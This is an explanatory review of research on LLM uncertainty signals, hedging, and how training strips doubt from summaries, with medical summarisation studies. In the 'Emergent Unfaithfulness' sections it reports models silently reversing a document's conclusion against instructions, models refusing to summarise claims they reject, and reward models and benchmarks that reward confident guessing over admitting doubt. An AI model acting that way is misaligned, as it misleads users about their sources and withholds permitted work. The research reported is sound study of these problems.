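Token probability is also a weaker signal in running text. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals in 23 open models and seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampling agreement, hedges (converted to numbers using people's ratings) and stated percentages. They then removed the answer options and let some of the models answer freely. The average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedges, though both are very poor. In free text, token probabilities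 reflect fluency more than confidence, so the multiple-choice results are a poor guide to how well they would work on a summary.

For sampling agreement, the software sends the same request several times, with some chance in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten answers to a multiple-choice question are B, agreement is 70%. Two summaries seldom match word for word, so free text needs another step. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that a second language model makes. If pₖ is the share of the samples in group k, a simple version is:

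H = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

H is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. For longer responses, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measures confidence by counting contradictions. The model writes K further responses, and a judge model marks which of them contradict a given sentence. The confidence in that sentence is the share of the K responses that do not contradict it, so if two out of ten do, the confidence is 0.8.

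A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations without changing the model. A basic one multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, σ is the squeezing function, and w and b are learned from answers already marked right or wrong. A probe can give an estimate before the model writes anything, because the activations exist as soon as the model has read the prompt. Users of commercial chatbots cannot access these activations.

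*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* compares these signals on 1,000 trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a measure based on the first token's probabilities, up to 0.837 for a probe, and 0.999 for ten samples. The last figure may not reflect what a user could achieve, because the score behind it seems to be the number of correct samples, which can't be counted without an answer key. A user without a key can count only how many samples agree, and a model can be consistently wrong. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, Gemma got 36.5% wrong in all ten samples, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer each time.

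### Two doses and twenty identical samples

Suppose the note for a patient taking metoprolol, a heart drug, reads "Metoprolol 50 mg daily. Increase 100 mg from Monday." The writer may have meant an increase *to* 100 mg or *by* 100 mg, which would make 150 mg. A model summarises the note as "Metoprolol increased to 100 mg daily" in 20 of 20 samples.

Agreement is 100% and the semantic entropy is 0. The token "100" probably has a high probability too, since the model generates it every time. Twenty matching answers are good evidence that the model usually gives 100 mg. If it gave 100 mg less than 86% of the time, it would produce twenty matching answers of 100 mg less than 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the agreement isn't evidence about what the writer meant, and a doctor who relied on the score would see no reason to check the dose.

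The model's choice may be sensible, since doubling a dose is less drastic than tripling it. But a doctor reading a faithful summary would still learn that the note is unclear. Agreement would also have been 100% if the model had written "increase of 100 mg, unclear whether to or by" in all 20 samples, so the score is the same whether the summary keeps the ambiguity or hides it.

The opposite failure occurs when there are several good answers. Suppose a hospital letter reports a new kidney problem, a change of drug and a scan due in March, and the user asks for the main point in one sentence. Of 20 samples, seven mention the kidney problem, seven the change of drug and six the scan. All are faithful to the letter, but none of the three statements implies another, so they form three groups. The largest has 35% of the samples, and the entropy is 1.10. An office that checked the highest-entropy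 summaries first would check these before the dose.

Token probabilities have the same fault. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the simplest case, a request with N equally good answers. Each answer can have a probability of at most 1/N, so the usual uncertainty score, −ln p, is at least ln N even if the model makes no mistakes. Counting contradictions would help with the hospital letter, because the three statements are compatible, but not with the dose, where no sample contradicts another.

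### Tests on ambiguous questions

*Why Don't You Know?* measured both failures on 539 sets of three questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. One such question asks which Indo-Aryan language is mainly spoken in the Jammu region and became an official language of India in 2003. The second asks for one of several valid answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third omits essential information, as in a question about the language "mainly spoken in that region". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked each one and rewrote many of the ambiguous ones.

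The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to answers from five models. To compare the measures, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the accuracy of the rest. The resulting score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 if the measure works no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if it works as well as discarding the wrong answers first. A response to an ambiguous question counted as right only if it asked for clarification. The table gives averages over the five models.

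| Measure | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated percentage | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 measures got worse when there was any source of doubt besides the model's own ignorance. When a question had several valid answers, correct answers got higher uncertainty scores, which made them look like errors. On ambiguous questions, the models were less uncertain than on questions they got wrong, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain answers would tend to find ordinary mistakes before unjustified guesses about what the question meant. The measures still did better than chance in every column.

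Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were told to provide only the answer. A less restrictive prompt might have helped, as it did for one model in Östling and Kurfalı's test of contradictory articles.

A smaller test of the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 covered only sampling and stated percentages. When ambiguous questions were added to the single-answer ones, the AUROC of GPT-5.4's stated percentage fell slightly, from 0.625 to 0.577, while that of its best sampling measure fell from 0.745 to 0.435. GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern. For these two models, stated percentages were more robust to ambiguity than agreement between samples. This was not true of the older GPT-4.1, whose stated confidence fell from an AUROC of 0.921 to 0.662 when ambiguous questions were added.

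The questions were short and factual, and the researchers warn that uncertainty may work differently in summarisation. One difference is that their ambiguous questions lack the information needed to answer them, whereas a summariser is given the ambiguous passage and can quote it.

### Detecting ambiguity separately

If one score cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, a second score for ambiguity might help. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) first tested whether existing uncertainty scores could identify ambiguous questions. One such question asked what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word", and the answer could be dyslexia or an anagram. With Llama 3.1 8B, six uncertainty scores had AUROCs of only 0.54 or 0.55, while classifiers using the model's activations reached 0.71 and 0.73.

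They then trained one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and mixed the two according to the estimated probability a that a question is ambiguous:

error score = (1 − a) × E(clear) + a × E(ambiguous)

Adding information about ambiguity lets the system rely on uncertainty where it is informative and discount it elsewhere. This improved the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some uncertainty measures. It even helped on a trivia collection that is supposed to be unambiguous, though about 16% of its questions turned out to be underspecified.

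The result for conflicting evidence is less encouraging. One of the test collections consists of yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. On these questions, the two classifiers using activations had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.60, and no other feature did better. The collection has only 100 validation questions, but of the three it most resembles a set of contradictory documents.

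In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect ambiguous medical questions before the model answers. They took clear questions from medical exams and had a language model such as GPT-4o make each one vague by leaving out clinical details, using broader terms or adding a mild contradiction. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is vague because the safe answer depends on the patient. The probe takes the activations at the question's last token as input and is trained to output 0 for the clear version and 1 for the vague one. If the output is above a chosen threshold, the system asks the user for more information. Across four open models, the probe's AUROC was on average 49% higher than the comparison methods', and asking for clarification improved accuracy by 9.48%.

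A probe trained on pairs like these might partly learn to recognise GPT-4o's style. Staliūnaitė and colleagues make a related objection to earlier work that compared original questions with rewritten ones, because the wording differs systematically between the two. People confirmed that more than 95% of the rewrites were properly ambiguous, but the rewrites could still differ in style.

A summariser also can't always ask for clarification, since the doctor who wrote the metoprolol note may have gone home. It can flag the unclear phrase, but only if it can locate it. This probe gives one score for the whole input, which is enough for a one-line question but much less helpful for a ten-page medical record.

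### Better information than the model states

Probes can also estimate whether an answer is right, and they are often better calibrated than the model's own percentage. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* studied an 8-billion-parameter model that reads news articles and predicts events, a task close to weighing uncertain evidence. The model's stated probabilities above 50% were too high. Only 70% of the forecasts it put at about 93% proved right, and only 44% of those it put at about 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe.

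The two had almost the same AUROC, however, at about 0.76. The probe's numbers were more realistic, but they were no better for identifying which forecasts would fail. Anyone with enough past forecasts could do much the same without a probe by relabelling "93%" as "70%". The researchers tested this kind of relabelling separately on maths problems. For a model already trained in calibration, the relabelled percentages had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better than any other signal, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

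The case for probes is stronger with GLM-4.5-Air, a larger general-purpose model. On the same kind of forecasts, a probe reduced the ECE from 0.255 to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783, so this model's activations contained information that its stated probabilities lacked.

Another experiment removed one news article at a time from the forecasting model's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader would not have learned from it that the article mattered. The probe's estimate also shifted in those 107 cases, moving in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of them.

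In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tried to make a model's stated confidence match what a probe can read from its activations. They had three small open models attempt each maths problem 50 times to measure each model's success rate on that problem. A probe could predict this rate from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80.

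A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Activations could therefore shift towards "likely to be right" with almost no effect on the percentage the model gave. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the two directions were largely opposed, at −0.63 on a related measure. This is a reason to request the rating separately from the answer, at least with small models.

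To change the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar used a technique called steering. They asked for confidence ratings under 11 different wordings, some of which encouraged caution and others boldness. For each question they subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings, and averaged the differences to get a vector v. During generation they added a multiple of it to the model's activations h:

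h(new) = h + α × v

Raising α from −0.75 to 0.75 increased Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 18% to 86%. For each new problem, the system uses the probe to estimate the model's success rate and picks the α that should make the model state that figure. Expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

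Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Steering shows that the confidence direction influences what the model says, but the improved calibration comes from the probe. The steering is designed to make the model repeat the probe's estimate, which anyone with access to the activations could display directly. The probe learned from answers marked right or wrong, so it might have learned, for example, that the model usually fails at geometry, even if the model has no estimate of its own chances of being right.

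The method also needs questions with verifiable answers, as Miao and Ungar acknowledge. Neither "100 mg" nor "150 mg" is a correct reading of the metoprolol note. To train a probe for summaries, people would have to label examples by whether the summary preserved the uncertainty in the source.

### Do hedges track the model's confidence?

Readers see words, so it matters whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures this match, known as faithful calibration, with a formula for a response with N assertions:

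F = 1 − (1/N) × Σₙ |decₙ − confₙ|

Here decₙ is the decisiveness of assertion n (how firmly the text states it), from 0 to 1, and confₙ is the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate from repeated samples. For example, suppose a model responds "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the first assertion has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, then F = 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The hedge on the birth year expresses more doubt than the model's samples support.

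A language model usually rates the decisiveness. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.884 with people's ratings of short texts, so this part of the measurement is fairly sound. The confidence estimate is more of a problem, because wording can match the model's confidence perfectly and still distort the certainty of the source. "Metoprolol increased to 100 mg daily" is fully decisive and all 20 samples agree with it, so F is 1. If the model had instead written "possibly increased to 100 mg", with a decisiveness of 0.5, F would have dropped to 0.5 even though the wording was closer to the note.

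F also gives high scores to models that are confident about nearly everything and never hedge. Researchers therefore often use cMFG, which sorts assertions by internal confidence, averages F within each level, and weights every level equally. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's internal confidence. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

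These scores may be slightly too harsh. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that confidence levels that never occur count as 0.5. With ten levels, a model whose confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1 would score only 0.7 even if its wording matched perfectly. The paper proposes a revised score, cMFG*, that covers only the range of confidence the model shows.

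*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that nearly all the models it tested answered decisively even when their sampled answers disagreed. Asking the models to express uncertainty produced some hedges, but these did not track how much the answers disagreed. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, found the same mismatch in strong models and reduced it with further training.

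A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for instance by writing "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 80%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions, by averaging a model's internal confidence across its uses of each hedge. Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a hedge's average confidence on some questions predicted its confidence on others from the same set with an error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 between different sets. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a reader could learn little about a model's confidence from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

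Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but largely because the ranking included the absence of a hedge as an option. Excluding that option lowered the rank correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

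## How training favours firm wording

Models could learn to drop hedges at several points in training. Developers first train a base model on a huge collection of text. Post-training then usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as maths problems.

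The base model may have learned to imitate genres that leave out hedges. The people who compare answers may favour confident ones, and the tests that developers use to rank models may give no credit for "I don't know". There is evidence for each of these pressures, but no experiment appears to have measured how much any of them contributes to lost hedges in summaries. The closest experiments concern a different fault, in which models alter claims that contradict what they have learned.

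### Habits learned from text

Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn the conventions of each genre and apply them regardless of how certain the source is. Science journalism favours confident, attention-grabbing language, whereas radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt and academics are expected to hedge. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies of human writers, which found that media coverage inflated about 30% of scientific findings.

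Genre could explain why certainty changed most in the news rewrites and least in the X-ray sentences. But it doesn't explain why the paraphrased scientific findings often lost their hedges, which academic conventions should have protected. Belem and colleagues offer another possibility, that a general scientific claim may resemble text in the model's training data, so the model uses a familiar, firmer phrasing, while an X-ray finding concerns one patient who isn't in that data. They didn't test either explanation.

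According to Belem and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how models at different stages of training answered questions, and found that a preference for emphatic expressions of certainty emerged after training on human preferences. The base models had already been trained on news, so news text can't be the whole explanation, at least for question answering.

### Raters and reward models

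Developers often use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. They fit it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that, when two answers differ only in a hedge, people choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its starting point. In the mathematically ideal result, a score gap of g multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(g/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a model that began by hedging half of these answers would end up hedging fewer than 2% of them. The 60% is invented,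 and real training stops short of this ideal, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters could make a model hedge much less often.

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined datasets of human preferences used for training and found that raters were biased against uncertain language, perhaps without knowing it. Switching to another training algorithm would not remove this bias, because any method that learns from the raters' choices can learn it too.

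Reward models show the same bias. Leng and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct, which trained the assistants to be overconfident. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar result for more recent reward models, all of which significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one, although the hedge would have warned a reader. When the right answer contained a hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

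Reward models trained on ordinary preferences tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty, but the researchers were able to reduce this bias. They compared the reward models' average activations for answers with and without such expressions, and used the difference to adjust the scoring. The adjusted reward models scored hedged answers higher, and the size of the change depended on how uncertain the model really was.

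Penalising hedges makes some sense when a question has a known answer, since "Paris" is more useful than "possibly Paris". In a summary, however, the hedge is part of the source's content. A reward model that has learned to penalise "may" could score "pneumonia" above "possible pneumonia" even when the X-ray report says "may represent pneumonia". This is inferred from tests on questions with right and wrong answers, and Belem and colleagues also treat post-training as an untested explanation for their results.

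Preference training may also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who describe a "preference collapse" in which the model concentrates its probability on one answer at the expense of others that could be correct. If this also happens with ambiguous text, it could help explain why a model gives the same reading of an unclear dose in all 20 samples. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the loss of calibration across the whole of post-training, so their result can't isolate the effect of raters' preferences.

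### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that some errors begin in the base model, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They explain the failure to admit ignorance separately, attributing it largely to how developers test models.

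Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have narrowed each of the other 40 down to four equally likely options. One model guesses on those 40 and gets about 10 right and 30 wrong. The other says "I don't know" each time. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the guesser scores about 70 and the cautious model 60, even though only the guesser made errors. Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

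A penalty for errors can reverse this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the instructions, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores zero. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies the rule to the two models above.

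| Threshold | Penalty per error | Guesser's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 25% | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind, but tests of language models rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer containing false statements. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main tests because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive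 to guess in place.

The proof shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but not that this reward made today's models overconfident. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations would have to influence models indirectly, through developers keeping the training methods that raise their scores. That is plausible, since developers compete on these tests, but the evidence consists of a proof and a survey of tests, without an experiment that trains the same model under both grading rules. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) appropriately limit their claim to incentives in the title of the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

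The incentive to word summaries firmly depends on how developers grade summaries as well as exam questions. A grader looking for "100 mg" would give no credit to "increase of 100 mg, unclear whether to or by", even if that is exactly what the source supports. But a grader that compares the summary with its source could reward the cautious version.

### Claims that the model rejects

The pressures described so far would mostly make text firmer. Models also change source claims that contradict what they have learned, which can make the claims firmer or weaker, or reverse them.

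*Emergent Unfaithfulness* measures this with 940 pairs of documents. Each document, about 264 words long on average, presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim, which the model should accept in one and reject in the other. For example, one document reports that infants should sleep on their backs, and its partner that they should sleep on their stomachs. Each model had to summarise every document in one sentence. The measure is the difference in how often the summaries were faithful:

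gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

A summary still counted as faithful if it reported a false claim and added a separate note that the claim was wrong. Another language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and on 100 outputs it agreed every time with the majority of five people.

The researchers tested 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models), some from different stages of the same training. All had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points for a small model without safety training to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lack of skill can't explain this, because every checkpoint summarised at least 94% of the accepted claims faithfully. Larger models often had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Asking the larger version to reason first widened its gap to 40.7.

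The most serious failure was reversing a document's conclusion without disclosing the change. One document concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous to others. GPT-4o summarised it as finding "no empirical evidence" for this, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated. The summary is closer to the truth than the document, but someone using it to check what the document claims, perhaps to write a rebuttal, would think no rebuttal was needed.

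Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the rejected safety-related claims and silently reversed only 1.3%, so the size of a gap doesn't show how often a model silently reverses claims. A refusal is inconvenient, but the user can see it and read the document instead.

#### What changes during training

For four models, the researchers could measure the gap after each stage of post-training.

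| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In every case, the largest increase came with preference training. In Tulu 3 70B, preference training also made the changes harder to see. On rejected safety-related claims, such as medical misinformation and stereotypes, faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3% and silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging, which signals some doubt, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

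There was almost no gap on subjective topics, such as whether neuroscience can fully explain consciousness and whether immigration lowers wages. With the simple prompt, every checkpoint was within four points of zero on these topics, compared with average gaps of 30.7 points on safety-related claims and 16.8 on facts and maths. The paper attributes this to models needing a confident belief of their own before they override a document, and having none on contested questions. This is persuasive for consciousness but less so for the whole category, which also includes a claim that the Armenian genocide is exaggerated for political purposes. The researchers sorted claims by topic, but measuring how strongly each model rejects each claim would be a better test.

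To find out what causes the gap, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without examples of safety behaviour in its post-training data. After preference training, removing those examples reduced the gap on safety-related claims from 40.4 to 32.9 points. This is experimental evidence that safety data contribute to that gap, but they account for less than a fifth of it, so the paper's description of safety training as "a primary driver" seems too strong. On facts and maths, removing the examples increased the gap from 20.8 to 25.0 points.

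They also repeated the preference stage of Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 new pairs, in each of which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a rejected claim. This left a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after the usual preference training, so the data used in this stage clearly matter. However, the fine-tuned model they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same conditions. The new pairs therefore avoided most of the usual increase but did not improve on the starting point, and some of the benefit may come from leaving out the usual pairs. The researchers did not measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

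It is less clear why ordinary preference data have this effect. The paper proposes that raters or their automated substitutes reject faithful summaries of harmful claims because the summaries themselves look harmful. But Tulu 3's own reward model scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of matched pairs about safety-related claims and 97.4% of pairs about subjective topics. It usually scored the unfaithful answer higher only for simple factual falsehoods, where the faithful answer scored higher in just 23.1% of pairs. The reward for faithfulness is therefore weaker where models are least faithful, but it still favours the faithful answer for most safety-related claims. The experiments also don't show whether the preference data or the training algorithm contributes more to the problem, since the researchers did not train matched models with different algorithms on the same data.

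#### When the change adds doubt

The documents in the main test were written to sound authoritative. The researchers also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With the simple prompt, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful, but silent reversals almost disappeared, with two in 4,592 responses across both prompts. Instead, the models added hedges in 22.6% to 34.1% of their summaries, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims". The researchers suggest that models soften the claims in informal posts instead of reversing them because those posts state them less forcefully.

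A hedge of this kind makes the text less certain, whereas summaries of tentative findings usually err by sounding too certain. It can also mislead, because a reader can't tell whether the doubt came from the source or from the model. These posts had no matched versions with claims the models accept, so the figures don't show how much of the hedging was a reaction to false claims.

A separate note is a better way to disagree, but a badly worded instruction can suppress it. When the researchers told models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, most became more faithful, while Gemma 3 12B became less faithful. It had often reported a stereotype accurately and then added a disclaimer. With the instruction, the share of its summaries of such claims that were faithful fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

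### Why beliefs did not predict lost hedges

These results seem to conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that models' views on scientific claims had no meaningful link with whether they made the claims firmer or weaker. The choice of claims may explain the conflict. Belem and colleagues used published findings, many of them narrow results on which a model probably has only a mild opinion. The documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* included claims that the Sun orbits the Earth and that vaccines permanently alter human DNA. If only strong beliefs affect summaries, they could matter a great deal for those documents and hardly at all for an ordinary psychology paper. The near-zero gap on subjective topics is consistent with this explanation.

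The two studies also measured different things. Belem and colleagues compared how certain two texts sound, using a judge they had validated only for pairs that make the same claim. A silent reversal makes a different claim, perhaps with the same certainty, so their scale can't properly measure it. A study could test this explanation by measuring how strongly a model believes each claim, from mild to firm, and then tracking both hedges and reversals in the same summaries.

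A version of the Tulu experiment for lost hedges would take two copies of one fine-tuned model and give each different preference training. For the first copy, the preferred summary would always keep the source's hedges. For the second, raters would choose freely. If only the second copy started turning "may" into "is", this would show that raters' preferences are a cause. If both did, the change would more likely come from the base model or from fine-tuning.

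## Summaries of medical records and medical evidence

Hospitals use language models to summarise patients' records, patients use them to understand radiology reports, and researchers use them to sift and condense medical studies. Models do best with patient records, where reviewers in several comparisons rated their summaries at least as highly as doctors'. The models' ratings of their own certainty are much less useful. In a large test on radiology reports, those ratings barely distinguished good answers from dangerous ones.

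### Patient records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. The information is scattered across admission notes, test results and drug charts, and the doctor often has little time to collect it.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had GPT-4 summarise 100 randomly chosen emergency visits. Of the summaries, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% omitted relevant clinical information. A third had no errors, compared with a tenth for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures count summaries with at least one error, so the share of wrong claims would be much lower. Some of the hallucinations concerned details redacted from the original notes, a problem that would not arise in a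 hospital's live system. The errors posed little serious danger, averaging 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Some researchers grade the harm that errors could cause as well as counting them, because a count gives a wrong date the same weight as a missed allergy. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), from the London company Tortus AI, combines a scheme for classifying errors, a procedure for comparing successive versions of a summarising system, and an assessment of potential harm. A developer needs both counts and harm grades because a new prompt can reduce the number of errors without removing the dangerous ones. But the grade depends on what the assessor expects the next doctor to do. Changing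 "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" is harmless if that doctor orders another X-ray anyway, but could be serious if the doctor stops looking for other causes.

#### Comparisons with doctors

Doctors' own summaries contain errors too, so a fair test of AI summaries compares them with doctors' summaries. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) compared 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 649 that doctors had written for other stays at five London hospital sites. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors rated the summaries without knowing which were written by AI. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the doctors' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

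The reviewers also scored the harm that missing or incorrect information could do. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries had a harm score of 3 or higher for the clinical account, compared with 45.1% of the doctors' summaries. For requested actions and plans after discharge, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. The study was retrospective, so nobody used the AI summaries to treat patients. Half of the patients had stayed three days or less, and longer, more complicated stays would be a harder test.

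An earlier comparison had the opposite result on harm. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers in San Francisco compared AI and doctors' summaries of 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Reviewers had no overall preference, but the AI summaries were more likely to contain errors and scored higher for potential harm (0.84 against 0.36, out of 7). The two studies used different models, instructions and reviewers, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One likely factor is the quality of the doctors' summaries. Reviewers in London would have sent back 30% of the doctors' summaries in their study for more than minor changes, so software had a lot of room to do better.

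*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch academic hospital. Reviewers found no significant difference in correctness, though the doctors' summaries were slightly more complete and the AI's slightly more concise. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI version in 85.3%. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, blinded reviewers rated one-line AI summaries higher than doctors' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but felt that the doctors gave more nuance about the patient's situation. The AI summaries tended to be better when the notes the software read included imaging reports and heart scans.

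#### A tool inside the hospital record

The choice of notes is a bigger concern in at least one system already in use. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summariser built into electronic health records, in an August 2026 preprint covering 706 summaries of 445 encounters across seven hospitals. On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the patient's notes. A finding recorded in only one note could easily be lost, although the tool didn't necessarily miss 94% of the information, because hospital notes repeat one another a good deal.

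The researchers built an automatic detector that splits a summary into single facts and flags those it judges to be hallucinated. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary. The article calls these facts "fabricated", which is stronger than the evidence supports, because doctors had validated the detector on only five summaries. They agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. If all nine were false alarms and that rate held across all the summaries, about 3% of all facts would have been wrongly flagged, and the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%. That is still high, but five summaries are too few to establish the rate.

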